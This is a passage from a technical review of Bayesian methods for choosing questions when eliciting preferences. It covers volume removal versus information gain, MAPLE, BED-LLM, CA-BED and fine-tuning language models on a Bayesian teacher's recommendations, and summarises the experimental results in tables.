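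The number of questions is a poor measure of effort when the questions have different formats. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) counts a comparison as one unit of effort and a ranking of $k$ options as $k$ units. By this rule, ranking nine jobs would take as much effort as nine comparisons. Participants in Zintgraf and colleagues' study took less than twice as long to answer a ranking question as to answer a comparison, probably because they had only one new job to place. The rule is more plausible for lists that people rank from scratch.

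A larger experiment, in which 360 people judged text summaries and image colours, also favours lists. In *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, the mix of ratings and rankings that did best was a ranked list in which people could also show how far apart the options were.

### Options too alike or too far apart

Some comparisons are hard because the two options are almost the same. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, found that a popular rule for choosing questions favours such pairs. They studied robots that learn how a person wants them to move by showing two possible movements and asking which is better. The rule, called volume removal, picks the question expected to eliminate the largest share of the belief. For a pair, its score is

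$$V = 1 - P(A)^2 - P(B)^2 = 2\,P(A)\,P(B)$$

where $P(A)$ and $P(B)$ are the predicted probabilities of the two answers, averaged over the belief. The score is highest when both are one half, so the rule simply picks the question whose answer is hardest to predict. Two identical movements get the highest possible score.

Bıyık and colleagues prove that this happens with any number of options. Their proof squares the probabilities before averaging them, while the rule averages them first, but the conclusion holds either way. They argue that volume removal had worked in practice only because the search for the best question tends to stop at other, more useful pairs.

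Expected information gain (EIG) avoids the problem because it is zero for a question that everyone answers at random. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a robot that knows only that a person's preferred speed is between 0 and 10 metres per second. Under volume removal, the robot might ask the person to compare 4.9 and 5.1. The table compares this question with three others, assuming that utility falls by 1 for each metre per second away from the preferred speed and that answers follow the Bradley–Terry model.

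| Speeds compared (m/s) | Volume removal score | Average probability of the person's less likely answer | EIG (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 0.50 | 50% | 0 |
| 4.9 and 5.1 | 0.50 | 45% | 0.007 |
| 2.5 and 7.5 | 0.50 | 7% | 0.74 |
| 0 and 10 | 0.50 | 7% | 0.76 |

In simulations of four tasks, including driving a car and tossing an object into a basket, EIG learned faster than volume removal. It also led to far fewer wrong answers than volume removal, but only slightly fewer than random questions.

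Letting the simulated users answer "about equal" reduced mistakes further. In this version, a person chooses A with probability

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\delta - (u(A) - u(B))}}$$

and B in the same way, and otherwise answers "about equal". With $\delta = 1$, they give that answer to 46% of questions about identical options. In three of the four tasks, the system learned more slowly if it discarded these answers, so they were informative in themselves.

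Bıyık and colleagues also tested the rules on people. Fifteen participants watched two simulated robots and twelve watched a real one. For each robot, they answered 15 questions chosen by EIG and 15 chosen by volume removal, in random order. They rated the EIG questions as significantly easier for all three robots. With the simulated robots, they also reported significantly fewer pairs they could not tell apart, and preferred the movements the robots had learned through EIG.

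The ratings show that questions that are easy under the response model also feel easier to people, which a simulation could not establish. But the participants saw no random questions, so it remains unclear whether EIG's questions are easier than random ones.

A system can also use EIG to decide when to stop asking questions, if the designer assigns each question a penalty in bits. Bıyık and colleagues prove that the system should stop as soon as no question's EIG exceeds its penalty. Planning further ahead would not change this, because earlier answers can only reduce the information a question is expected to add. The penalty is hard to choose, and they tuned it on 100 simulated users.

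Answering comparison questions may also be easier than showing a robot what to do. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) compares 12 people who answered such questions with 12 from an earlier study who corrected a robot by moving it by hand. The comparisons removed the physical effort, but mental workload did not differ significantly between the groups. With groups this small, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

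In the speed example, the most extreme pair has the highest EIG. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, argue that people also give unreliable answers when two options are too different to have much common ground for comparison. In their model, the person has an ideal option, and the noise in their judgement of any other option grows with its squared distance from the ideal. If $d_A$ and $d_B$ are the distances of the two options, the probability of choosing A is

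$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}, \qquad z = \frac{d_B^2 - d_A^2}{\sigma_0 \sqrt{d_A^4 + d_B^4}}$$

where $\sigma_0$ sets the amount of noise. Take a person whose ideal speed is 6 metres per second, with $\sigma_0 = 0.5$. They choose the better option 63% of the time between 4.9 and 5.1, 83% of the time between 2.5 and 7.5, and 73% of the time between 0 and 10. With this response model, EIG favours options a moderate distance apart.

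Nadagouda and colleagues found in simulations that their method learned preferences faster than random questioning. But they did not measure how the reliability of people's answers changes with distance, so the model's central assumption is untested.

### Screening questions with a language model

A response model cannot account for everything that makes a question hard. For instance, a driver may not know which of two routes is gentler on an electric car's battery. *MAPLE* (Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein, 2024) lets users say when a question is too hard and uses a language model to avoid asking similar ones.

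MAPLE describes a route by concepts such as speed, safety and scenery, and its utility is a weighted sum of the route's scores on them. The user starts with an instruction in their own words. The language model reads it several times and proposes a set of weights each time. MAPLE combines these proposals with the user's later choices:

$$P(w \mid \text{choices, remarks}) \propto P(\text{choices} \mid w)\; e^{-\beta_l\, \bar{d}(w)}$$

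The first factor is the Bradley–Terry model. In the second, $\bar{d}(w)$ is the average distance between $w$ and the proposed weights, and $\beta_l$ sets how much the system trusts the language model. MAPLE then repeats three steps:

1. It ranks the candidate pairs of routes by an uncertainty score. The language model goes through the top ten and picks the first that it expects the user to be able to answer, based on their earlier remarks about difficulty.
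2. The user chooses a route. They can also explain the choice or comment on how hard it was.
3. MAPLE draws a new sample of weights from the updated belief.

Mahmud and colleagues tested MAPLE on routes from OpenStreetMap, with ten concepts, and on a simulated household robot, with five. They first chose the questions at random, to measure the effect of language alone. The baseline, B-REX, learns only from comparisons. The table gives the results after five comparisons, with instructions in everyday language. Accuracy is the share of new choices the system predicted correctly, and extra cost is how much worse its plan was than the best plan for the user.

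| System | Accuracy, routes | Extra cost, routes | Accuracy, robot | Extra cost, robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-REX | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 1.40 |
| MAPLE with Mistral 7B | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| MAPLE with GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| MAPLE with GPT-4o mini | 0.87 | 0.29 | 0.83 | 3.90 |
| MAPLE with Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| MAPLE with Mistral Large 2 | 0.85 | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.55 |

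The instruction helped most when there were few comparisons, and B-REX's accuracy approached MAPLE's as comparisons were added. MAPLE started out much more accurate because the researchers had written the instructions from the simulated users' true weights. When MAPLE used GPT-4o mini, however, the robot's extra cost was almost three times as high as with B-REX, because the model misread some instructions and inferred badly wrong weights.

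In the second experiment, MAPLE chose its questions using the uncertainty score, with and without screening by Gemini 1.5 Pro. The simulated user could not answer a question if the two routes were too similar on the concepts that mattered most to that user.

| How the system chose the pair of routes | Share of questions the user could answer |
|---|---|
| At random | 64% |
| Highest uncertainty score | 43% |
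| Highest uncertainty score, with screening | 58% |

Over 30 questions, screening adds four or five usable answers, and it improved accuracy clearly on the routes. But even with screening, the user could answer fewer questions than if the system had picked at random. Mahmud and colleagues note that the uncertainty score tends to select harder questions, and its formula explains why:

$$\text{score} = \mathbb{E}_w\big[1 - \max\{P(A \mid w),\, P(B \mid w)\}\big]$$

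This is the average probability of the person's less likely answer, which in the speed example is 50% for identical speeds and 7% for the useful pairs. The score therefore increases with the kind of uncertainty that EIG subtracts. Screening partly corrects for this, but the language model would probably have had fewer bad questions to remove if MAPLE had used EIG. Mahmud and colleagues say that MAPLE can use other scores, but they did not test EIG.

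Screening also requires a language model that can recognise hard questions. Suppose a proportion $a$ of the candidates are answerable, and the model accepts an answerable question with probability $Y_1$ and rejects an unanswerable one with probability $Y_0$. The proportion of accepted questions that the user can answer is then

$$\frac{a\,Y_1}{a\,Y_1 + (1-a)(1-Y_0)}$$

Screening raises the share of answerable questions above $a$ only if $Y_0 + Y_1$ is greater than 1. In the route task, the sum was 0.95 for Mistral 7B, so its screening would have slightly lowered the share. Gemini 1.5 Pro had $Y_0 = 0.62$ and $Y_1 = 0.72$, which predicts that 59% of questions would be answerable, close to the 58% observed. In the robot task, only about 20% of the top-ranked questions were answerable, and screening added at most three answers in 30.

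These experiments used only simulated users, which followed a fixed rule for which questions they could answer. Real users may find questions hard for many reasons and may not always say so.

### When answers change

A person who can answer a comparison may still answer it differently the next day. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier study in which participants decided which of two patients should receive a kidney. The researchers repeated six of the comparisons over ten daily sessions. On some of these, participants departed from their usual answer 10–18% of the time, and they were less consistent on comparisons they found difficult. Many participants also gave the patients' attributes noticeably different weights from one session to the next.

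Keswani and colleagues simulated such behaviour to test whether Bayesian question selection still helps. They compared BALD, the form of EIG that Houlsby and colleagues introduced, with random questions, using 50 simulated people per setting who each answered up to 50 comparisons. When they added noise to the difference in utility, BALD outperformed random questions even if the noise was large. When the weights themselves varied from one question to the next, BALD did better only if the variation was small.

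The Bradley–Terry model assumes noise in the utility difference, which mainly causes mistakes when two options have similar utility. If the weights also vary, the error grows with how much the options differ, so even comparisons between very different options can be unreliable.

Lasting changes of mind could remove BALD's advantage too. In one simulation, people switched to entirely new weights partway through. With five attributes, BALD on average overtook random selection within 20 comparisons of the switch. With ten attributes, it did no better than random selection and sometimes worse, because it was still using outdated answers to choose questions. Its lead also shrank when people cared about attributes missing from the model, which is a risk for systems with a fixed list of features, such as OPEN.

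Answers can also depend on the other options offered. Suppose 70% of people prefer a trip to Paris and 30% prefer one to London, and both trips include free coffee. If a travel agent adds the same London trip without coffee, the share choosing London with coffee may rise to 40%. The Bradley–Terry model cannot explain this, because under that model an extra option takes customers from both original trips in proportion to their shares.

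*Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model* (De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues) measured how much such effects matter for elicitation. In its response model, people have only a noisy sense of each option's utility, so they also compare the options attribute by attribute. London with coffee clearly beats London without it, which makes London with coffee look like a better choice overall. The researchers tested the model on recorded choices by 75 people, who had each judged at least 530 sets of three properties. For each person, the system selected 25 sets by EIG, looked up the recorded answers, and predicted the person's other choices. After each of the 25 questions, the model predicted these choices significantly better than Bradley–Terry did.

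The original researchers designed these sets to produce context effects, so the difference may be smaller for ordinary choices. The effect in the London example needs at least three options, which is a reason to compare only two at a time.

The response model can also matter for pairs. De Peuter and colleagues fitted the new model and Bradley–Terry to comparisons in which people chose the more compact of two voting districts. The new model predicted the choices only slightly better, but the utilities it inferred agreed much more closely with other participants' rankings of districts. Averaged over six sets of districts, the rank correlation was 0.62 for the new model and 0.16 for Bradley–Terry, where 1 is perfect agreement.

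## BED-LLM and information gain from a language model's own predictions

The response models in the previous section were formulas that researchers wrote in advance, usually for a fixed list of attributes. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) takes its predictions from a language model instead. A hypothesis about the person can then be any piece of text, such as a paragraph describing someone's taste in films, and the model predicts how a person who fits that text would answer. BED-LLM can therefore add a hypothesis about humour whenever the conversation makes one plausible, whereas OPEN was limited to a fixed list of features. Like OPEN, BED-LLM asks the question with the highest expected information gain (EIG), but the language model supplies both the belief and the answer probabilities.

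### One model, two joint distributions

Calculating EIG requires a joint distribution, which gives a probability for every combination of hypothesis and answer. In a consistent probabilistic model, it makes no difference whether the calculation starts from the hypothesis or from the answer. Language models are not consistent in this way:

$$p(\theta)\; p(r \mid \theta, q) \;\neq\; p(r \mid q)\; p(\theta \mid q, r)$$

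Here $\theta$ is a hypothesis about the person, $q$ is a question and $r$ is the answer. Each factor comes from a separate prompt, so the model's replies are not guaranteed to be consistent with each other.

Suppose a letting agency's client wants either a quiet flat or a central one, and the agency considers asking whether the client works from home. A language model prompted for the client's preference gives "quiet" a probability of 60%. It predicts that a client who wants a quiet flat would say "yes" half the time, and that one who wants a central flat would say "yes" a quarter of the time. With these probabilities, the question has an EIG of 0.05 bits.

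In the other order, the model first predicts a 50% chance that the client will say "yes". It then gives "quiet" a probability of 90% if told that the answer was "yes", and 50% if told that it was "no". The EIG is now 0.15 bits, three times as much as before. The agency's starting belief has also changed, because these figures imply a 70% chance that the client wants quiet.

### Why the hypothesis comes first

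BED-LLM starts from the hypothesis, mainly because the system only has to draw samples from the first factor but needs actual probabilities from the second to calculate an entropy. With the hypothesis first, the system calculates the entropy of an answer with a few possible values, whereas the reverse order would require the entropy of a hypothesis such as a paragraph about film taste, which can be worded in countless ways. Language models write good samples of long text, but Choudhury and colleagues argue that the entropy of such text is hard to estimate and is a poor measure of how uncertain the model is.

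The choice of hypothesis matters for the same reason. Many different programs can produce the same output, so when a system is trying to find out what program a user wants, its uncertainty about the code would include differences the user doesn't care about. Choudhury and colleagues suggest treating the output as the unknown quantity instead.

Starting from the hypothesis also lets the designer correct the belief before using it, and keeps that belief the same for every candidate question. Starting from the answer means that each question implies its own starting belief, as the agency's 70% shows, which conflicts with the theory behind EIG. The answer should come first only if the hypotheses are simple and the answers are free text, such as when a doctor must decide between two diagnoses from a patient's account of their symptoms.

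### One turn of the conversation

BED-LLM begins each turn by prompting the language model for a varied list of hypotheses, because separate requests produce too little variety. When Choudhury and colleagues asked a model 200 times for a celebrity who fitted two earlier answers, it kept giving the same few names, such as Vincent van Gogh. Language models also suggest hypotheses that contradict earlier answers. In one game, the answers had already established that the person was male, yet GPT-4o-mini's 15 suggestions included Rosa Parks and Angela Davis.

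The system therefore filters the list. For each hypothesis, the language model predicts the answers to all the earlier questions, and the system rejects the hypothesis if any answer the person gave had a predicted probability below 0.2. It keeps hypotheses that survived from the previous turn, and if it has fewer than 15, it repeats the process up to three times. It then gives the remaining hypotheses equal weight because the model's probabilities are overconfident.

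Next, the language model proposes 15 questions. In a guessing game, its prompt includes the hypotheses and an instruction to look for questions that divide them about evenly. For film tastes, where the hypotheses overlap, the prompt includes only the conversation history. The system estimates the EIG of each question, asks the one with the highest estimate, and adds the answer to the history.

This update is cruder than the one EIG assumes. Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely, and the chance of a "yes" is 90% under the first and 30% under the second. After a "yes", Bayes' rule would give the first hypothesis 75%, but BED-LLM leaves them equal because both pass the filter. After a "no", Bayes' rule would leave the first with 12.5%, but BED-LLM deletes it. The answer can still influence which new hypotheses the model suggests, but a deleted hypothesis cannot return because the filter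 would reject it again. As in the shopping system, a single mistaken answer can rule out the truth. This happens only if the language model was more than 80% sure that, under the true hypothesis, the person would answer differently.

### Estimating the gain

Because every question has a fixed set of possible answers, BED-LLM can estimate EIG in the same way as for comparisons, with hypotheses in place of weight vectors. With $N$ hypotheses, and $p_n$ for the answer probabilities that the language model predicts under hypothesis $n$,

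$$\text{EIG}(q) \approx H\left(\frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} p_n\right) - \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} H(p_n)$$

The first term is again the predictive entropy. The system reads the probabilities directly from the language model where it can, which gives a less noisy estimate than sampling answers and counting them. With 15 hypotheses and 15 questions, it needs 225 predictions per turn.

Choudhury and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a game in which the questioner already knows that the target is a man born in the 20th century. The numbers do not come from an experiment.

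| Question | Predictive entropy (bits) | Average entropy once the person is known (bits) | EIG (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born in Antarctica? | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Born in the 19th century? | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| An artist? | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| European? | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Prefers thrash metal to death metal? | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.01 |

The metal question is like the agency's question about the colour of the front door. Its answer is hard to predict, and knowing who the person was would make it only slightly easier. Earlier systems of this kind, including the shopping system, assumed that each hypothesis determines the answer, so they ranked questions by predictive entropy alone. Calculating the second term requires no further predictions.

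The estimate seems to need few hypotheses. In a check on five questions at one point in one game, the questions ranked the same with 10 hypotheses as with 85.

### Results on Twenty Questions

Choudhury and colleagues tested BED-LLM on 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 things ranging from clothing to mythical creatures. The questioner knew only the category. Six language models each played all 300 games, with a second copy of the same model answering. A game was a success if the system's best guess was correct after at most 20 questions. The table shows the average success rate over the six models and the time Qwen2.5-72B took to play all 100 animal games.

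| Method | Animals | Celebrities | Things | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 36% | 28% | 27% | 26 min |
| Prompting with written reasoning | 44% | 41% | 34% | 35 min |
| Most even split of the hypotheses | 75% | 52% | 40% | 2 h 31 min |
| BED-LLM | 86% | 74% | 52% | 2 h 29 min |
| BED-LLM, ranking by predictive entropy | 76% | 55% | 42% | 2 h 46 min |
| BED-LLM, language model picks the question | 50% | 35% | 30% | 45 min |
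| BED-LLM, answer before hypothesis | 61% | 39% | 28% | 41 h 14 min |
| BED-LLM, no filter | 33% | 29% | 18% | 3 h 11 min |

Choudhury and colleagues report an average gain of 37.4 percentage points over plain prompting. The average calculated from the table is 40, perhaps because the lower number also covers games between two different models. Some of this gain comes from better guessing, since plain prompting also lacked a filter to remove guesses that contradicted earlier answers.

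Comparing EIG with letting the language model pick the question is a clearer test of EIG, because both versions use the same filter and candidate questions. Choosing by EIG raised the success rate from 50% to 86% on animals and from 35% to 74% on celebrities. Subtracting the second entropy term added between 9 and 20 percentage points, depending on the category. Without the filter, the system did no better overall than plain prompting.

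BED-LLM's response model predicts an answer from the hypothesis alone, without the conversation, on the grounds that a good hypothesis already contains everything relevant. In a test of this choice, adding the conversation to the prompt lowered the success rate in 13 of 15 combinations of language model and category.

### Film preferences

The film experiment is closer to preference elicitation, because a person's taste has no single correct name. Choudhury and colleagues took 200 real users from the MovieLens dataset and had OpenAI's o3 model write a paragraph about each user's tastes, based on their ratings. A language model then played the user, with the paragraph in its prompt.

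BED-LLM's hypotheses were also paragraphs of this kind. The system asked five questions, each with four answers written by the language model and a fifth option, "none of the above". At each turn, it chose from eight candidate questions and aimed for at least five hypotheses. After every answer, the questioner recommended ten films, and the model that played the user rated from 1 to 5 how well each film suited the paragraph.

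The comparison included plain prompting and the version of BED-LLM that ranks questions by predictive entropy. BED-LLM's recommendations were rated highest, but its lead over plain prompting was less striking than in Twenty Questions. Ranking by predictive entropy did not improve on plain prompting. Choudhury and colleagues present the ratings in charts and give no values in the text.

BED-LLM's advantage was clearest when the questioner and the simulated user came from different model families. This is encouraging because real people's answers also differ from the questioner's predictions. In Twenty Questions, BED-LLM also kept its advantage when the answerer was changed.

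In this experiment, the same language model acted as the user and judged the recommendations, so a high rating means that the films matched a paragraph in that model's opinion. MovieLens contains real ratings, and Choudhury and colleagues could have held some back to test whether the users liked the recommended films. Five hypotheses is also a very small sample of possible tastes, and fewer than the ten for which they had checked that the ranking of questions was stable. A question can therefore score well because it separates those five paragraphs, even if none of them resembles the user.

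### Uncertainty of Thoughts, task disambiguation and CA-BED

Several predecessors of BED-LLM combined hypotheses with a search for informative questions. In *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to requests that leave part of the task unspecified. Their system generates possible solutions and asks the clarifying question with the highest information gain. They found that this resolved ambiguity better than having the model reason only about which question to ask. Choudhury and colleagues describe the method as giving the sampled solutions equal weight and, like the shopping system, looking for the question that splits them most evenly. The "most even split" row in the table gives results for this rule with BED-LLM's filter added.

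*Uncertainty of Thoughts* (Hu et al., 2024) also assumes fixed answers but plans more than one question ahead. It builds a tree of possible questions and answers over a known list of hypotheses and picks the question that leads to the best splits of that list.

Arnould, Aziz and colleagues (2026), in *CA-BED*, kept the tree and replaced the fixed answers with probabilities. The value of a question is the average over its possible answers, assuming that the system asks the best follow-up question after each:

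$$V(q) = \sum_r P(r \mid q)\, \max_{q'} V(q' \mid q, r)$$

The value at the end of each branch is the total fall in entropy since the start. CA-BED considers three questions at each step, with a lookahead depth of two. It prompts the language model to write the answer probabilities as numbers, because many current models either do not expose their internal probabilities or give ones that are too extreme. It then replaces each probability $P$ with $0.7P + 0.3$, so an answer that contradicts a hypothesis reduces its weight by at most 70% relative to a hypothesis that fits the answer perfectly.

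Softening the probabilities makes the system more tolerant of errors but slower. Finding one of 111 items takes about 7 well-chosen yes/no questions if each answer eliminates half the list. With softened probabilities, it takes about 11 such questions to raise the right item's probability to 80%, the level at which CA-BED stops. In the experiments, CA-BED averaged 12.8 questions and Uncertainty of Thoughts averaged 7.2.

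Arnould and colleagues tested both methods with DeepSeek-V3.2 as questioner and answerer. The two tasks were Twenty Questions with 111 everyday items and a set of 100 murder mysteries with five suspects each.

| Method | Murder mysteries | Twenty Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 27.6% | 57.7% |
| Uncertainty of Thoughts | 29.0% | 60.4% |
| Uncertainty of Thoughts, softened probabilities | 33.0% | 90.1% |
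| CA-BED, yes/no questions | 46.0% | 82.9% |
| CA-BED, multiple-choice questions | 38.0% | 89.2% |

In Twenty Questions, softening the probabilities accounts for all of CA-BED's improvement over Uncertainty of Thoughts. With softened probabilities, Uncertainty of Thoughts scored 90.1%, higher than CA-BED with yes/no questions. CA-BED did better on the murder mysteries, where evidence is more ambiguous, but the confidence intervals overlap. Multiple-choice questions shortened the average game of Twenty Questions to 8.8 turns but lowered the success rate in the mysteries, apparently because the language model could not write mutually exclusive answers.

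The experiments do not show whether planning ahead helps, because Uncertainty of Thoughts used the same lookahead depth as CA-BED, and Arnould and colleagues did not test a version that considers only the next answer. A simulation by Kriz and colleagues suggests that the benefit is small. They stopped games about animals at various points, had GPT-5 propose four questions at each, and simulated eight continuations of every question. Early in the game, the question that was best for the next answer was also the best over several answers in only 20–40% of cases. Yet planning for three questions left about 18 possible animals, compared with about 20 when considering only the next answer, a difference of less than 0.2 bits.

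Arnould and colleagues also gave the finished conversations to the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2 and asked for the solution. It solved 94.9% of the murder mysteries from plain prompting's conversations, but only 43.0% from CA-BED's. For Twenty Questions, the figures were 94.6% and 85.6%. Arnould and colleagues suggest that plain prompting often produces direct guesses, and a confirmed guess makes the solution easy to see. Yet plain prompting itself had solved only 27.6% of the mysteries. It seems to have gathered enough information in most cases but failed to draw the right conclusion, which better questions would not fix.

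### Two later tests and the cost

Other groups have had less success with BED-LLM. In *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026) tested their own reimplementation on two smaller models, with Qwen2.5-72B answering the questions. They used Choudhury and colleagues' list of animals and a list of 100 plants. The table gives the success rate within 20 questions.

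| Questioner | Category | Plain prompting | BED-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Animals | 7.6% | 19.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Plants | 6.8% | 22.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Animals | 35.0% | 26.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Plants | 11.8% | 21.0% |

BED-LLM beat plain prompting in three settings and fell almost nine points below it in the fourth. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that the method does not work reliably across models and categories, but they do not identify the cause. The 14-billion-parameter model may often have disagreed with the larger model's answers about animals, in which case the filter would have deleted the correct animal. Their scoring was also stricter than Choudhury and colleagues', because the questioner had to name the target in one of its 20 questions. Hartmann and colleagues' version of BED-LLM guesses whenever it has fewer than three hypotheses left, so it could waste several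 questions on wrong guesses if the filter had deleted the target.

Kriz and colleagues ran BED-LLM on Gemma-4-E4B, another small model, and found only modest gains over the same model with written reasoning. In some categories, BED-LLM did worse than the model without reasoning. They suspect the model's ability to represent the range of hypotheses and predict the answers limits the method. This would explain why results vary, since BED-LLM relies on one language model for its hypotheses, questions, response model and filter.

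Measurements of BED-LLM's running time vary just as widely. Choudhury and colleagues found that it took less than six times as long as plain prompting, or about a minute and a half per game. Hartmann and colleagues found it 25 to 36 times slower. Kriz and colleagues measured 2,376 seconds per game, or about two minutes for each of 20 questions. A minute and a half per game would be acceptable in a live conversation, but few clients would wait two minutes for every question.

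### Frontier models without a wrapper

The strongest model Choudhury and colleagues tested was GPT-4o, and current frontier models ask much better questions on their own. There is no known test of BED-LLM or CA-BED on the frontier models of late 2026. The nearest evidence comes from Arnould and colleagues, who repeated Twenty Questions with two small recent models. CA-BED raised the success rate of GPT-5.4-nano from 28.8% to 82.0%, and that of Gemini-3.1-flash-lite from 61.3% to 82.9%. Gemini-3.1-flash-lite did better without CA-BED and gained less from it, but two models are too few to establish a trend. In Choudhury and colleagues' animal games, the stronger GPT-4o gained slightly more from BED-LLM than GPT-4o-mini did.

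Potash's experiment with Wikipedia paragraphs indicates how much a wrapper might add. Without one, Kimi K3 won 56 of its 68 games, Gemini 3.8 Flash 55, Grok 4.6 51, GPT-5.6 Sol 49, GLM-5.3 45 and Claude Opus 5 28. The balance of answers suggests that every model except Claude Opus 5 may already have asked opening questions that provided at least 0.92 bits, which would leave little for EIG to add. These estimates are upper limits, though, because questions with lopsided odds in individual games can still produce balanced answers across many games.

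The losses leave more room for improvement. In 42–49% of them, the paragraph the model named fitted every answer as well as the target did, so the questions had not separated the two. An explicit list of remaining hypotheses would help a system detect this. Most other losses came from wrong answers. Choosing questions by EIG avoids those whose answers are uncertain even when the target is known, which should prevent some of these errors. But most of Claude Opus 5's mistaken "no" answers concerned facts stated in the target paragraph's first sentence. A response model would have confidently predicted "yes" to those questions, so using EIG would not have prevented the errors.

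Frontier models are also poor at judging when they know enough. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini-3-Flash and other models on problems with missing facts. For example, telling a penguin from a shark, a dolphin and a turtle, all of which can swim, requires facts about gills, eggs and feathers. The models often answered before they had enough information. In logic problems with two missing facts, they underestimated the number about four times as often as they overestimated it, and telling them the right number only slightly improved their choice of which facts to request. An explicit belief provides a stopping rule such as CA-BED's, but Huang and colleagues did not test one.

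## Training a language model to imitate a Bayesian questioner

BED-LLM and CA-BED leave the language model unchanged and add many predictions to every turn, which can take minutes. A developer can instead run a Bayesian program on thousands of simulated conversations, then fine-tune a language model to reproduce what the program did. This is a form of amortisation, because the developer does the Bayesian calculations once and the trained model works without them. Researchers call the program the teacher and the language model the student.

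### Copying predictions about flights

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) started with a task in which the model asks no questions. In each of five rounds, a simulated user chooses among three flights that differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The user gives each attribute a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, which makes 624 possible users, excluding one who is indifferent to everything. The model recommends a flight in each round and then learns which one the user wanted. Its score is how often it picks the user's favourite from new sets of three flights, so random guessing scores 33%.

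The teacher, the Bayesian Assistant, starts by assigning equal probability to all 624 users. After each choice, it discards the sets of weights that conflict with that choice and recommends the flight with the highest utility under the average of the remaining sets. It is right 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Most untrained language models barely improved after the first round. After five rounds, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters scored 37%, GPT-4.1 Mini 42% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 51%, while human participants in the same role scored 47%. Gemma did no better when prompted to reason step by step or when given 30 rounds.

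Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned three small open models on 6,240 conversations each. In one version, the models learned to reproduce the user's true choices. In the other, called Bayesian teaching, they learned to reproduce the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations, including the wrong ones. The table shows Gemma's accuracy after five rounds on flights and on two tasks it was not trained on, hotels and shopping. The last column gives the Bayesian Assistant's accuracy for flights and hotels, and for shopping it gives the accuracy of a Gemma model trained directly on that task.

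| Task | Untrained | Trained on true choices | Trained on the Assistant's recommendations | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 37% | 61% | 76% | 81% |
| Hotels | 37% | 53% | 66% | 81% |
| Web shopping | 54% | 61% | 73% | 84% |

The Assistant's guesses are better training material than correct answers. Suppose the evidence so far gives a 60% chance that a user wants flight 1 and a 40% chance that they want flight 2. The Assistant recommends flight 1 every time, but the true choice varies between conversations for reasons missing from the model's input. With enough examples, a model should learn the 60/40 split and still recommend flight 1, but Qiu and colleagues found that adding more conversations brought no significant improvement. They also ruled out the idea that any mistakes would help, because Gemma reached only 45% when they replaced 40% of the true choices with random wrong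 ones.

The shopping result matters most for preference elicitation. The products come from WebShop and have ordinary written descriptions, and the possible preferences are too varied to write down an exact Bayesian model. Training on flights still raised Gemma's accuracy on shopping by 19 percentage points. Part of this gain may come from a general habit of taking earlier choices into account, since training on true choices also helped. For Qwen, one of the other two models, the two kinds of training did not differ significantly on shopping.

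Qiu and colleagues also tested the models on choices by 500 people. Participants first stated their preferences about flights, but only 60% of their later choices matched those preferences, so the Assistant and the models trained on its recommendations did worse than with simulated users. The untrained models did better than with simulated users, because most people want cheap flights and the models' initial predictions already favored them, but they did not improve as they saw more choices. The trained models did improve, and they predicted people's choices better than the Assistant did, partly because the Assistant treats every choice as a hard constraint. A Bayesian model that allowed for mistakes would have been a stronger baseline.

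### Whether the student has a belief

A student model could give the same answers as its teacher without representing the user's preferences. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examined the internal activations of Qiu and colleagues' Gemma models. The model trained on the Assistant's recommendations agreed with the Assistant on 84% of flights, and the model trained on true choices agreed on 69%.

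Tsvilodub and colleagues trained linear readouts, called probes, to recover each model's belief about the user's weights from its activations, then calculated which flight that belief implied. For the model trained on the Assistant's recommendations, that flight matched the Assistant's recommendation 86% of the time, hardly more often than the model's own choices did. For the model trained on true choices, it matched 78% of the time, so that model's activations contained information about the user that the model did not use.

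They also overwrote part of the activations with a different belief. The first model usually changed its recommendation when the new belief implied a different one, with a balanced accuracy of 0.77. The second model's balanced accuracy was 0.52, close to chance. Bayesian teaching therefore seems to improve both the belief and its use. Most of the remaining gap between the student and the Assistant comes from errors in the belief.

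### A teacher that chooses comparisons

In the flight task, the model sees random sets of options. When Qiu and colleagues selected more informative sets, the Assistant became almost perfect after five rounds, so a student that could choose its own questions might learn much faster. In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, Li, Chang and Garcia (2026) trained a language model to choose its own questions. They used three tasks from *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (Badola, Simon and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reasoning over several turns of conversation.

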